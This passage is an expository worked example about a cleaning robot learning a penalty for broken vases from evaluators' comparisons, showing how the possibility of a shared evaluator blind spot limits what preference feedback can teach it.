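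The robot would learn less from the answer if its model allowed for blind spots. Suppose it starts with even odds on the two penalties and a 10 percent chance that none of the evaluators can see broken vases. Their preference for the reckless run then lowers the chance of a penalty of 20 only to about 9 percent. More answers from the same people would not lower it further, since the same blind spot would explain them all. At 9 percent, brisk cleaning has the better average outcome, but careful cleaning still has the better worst case. The designers have to supply the 10 percent, however, because the comparisons contain no evidence about what the evaluators failed to see.
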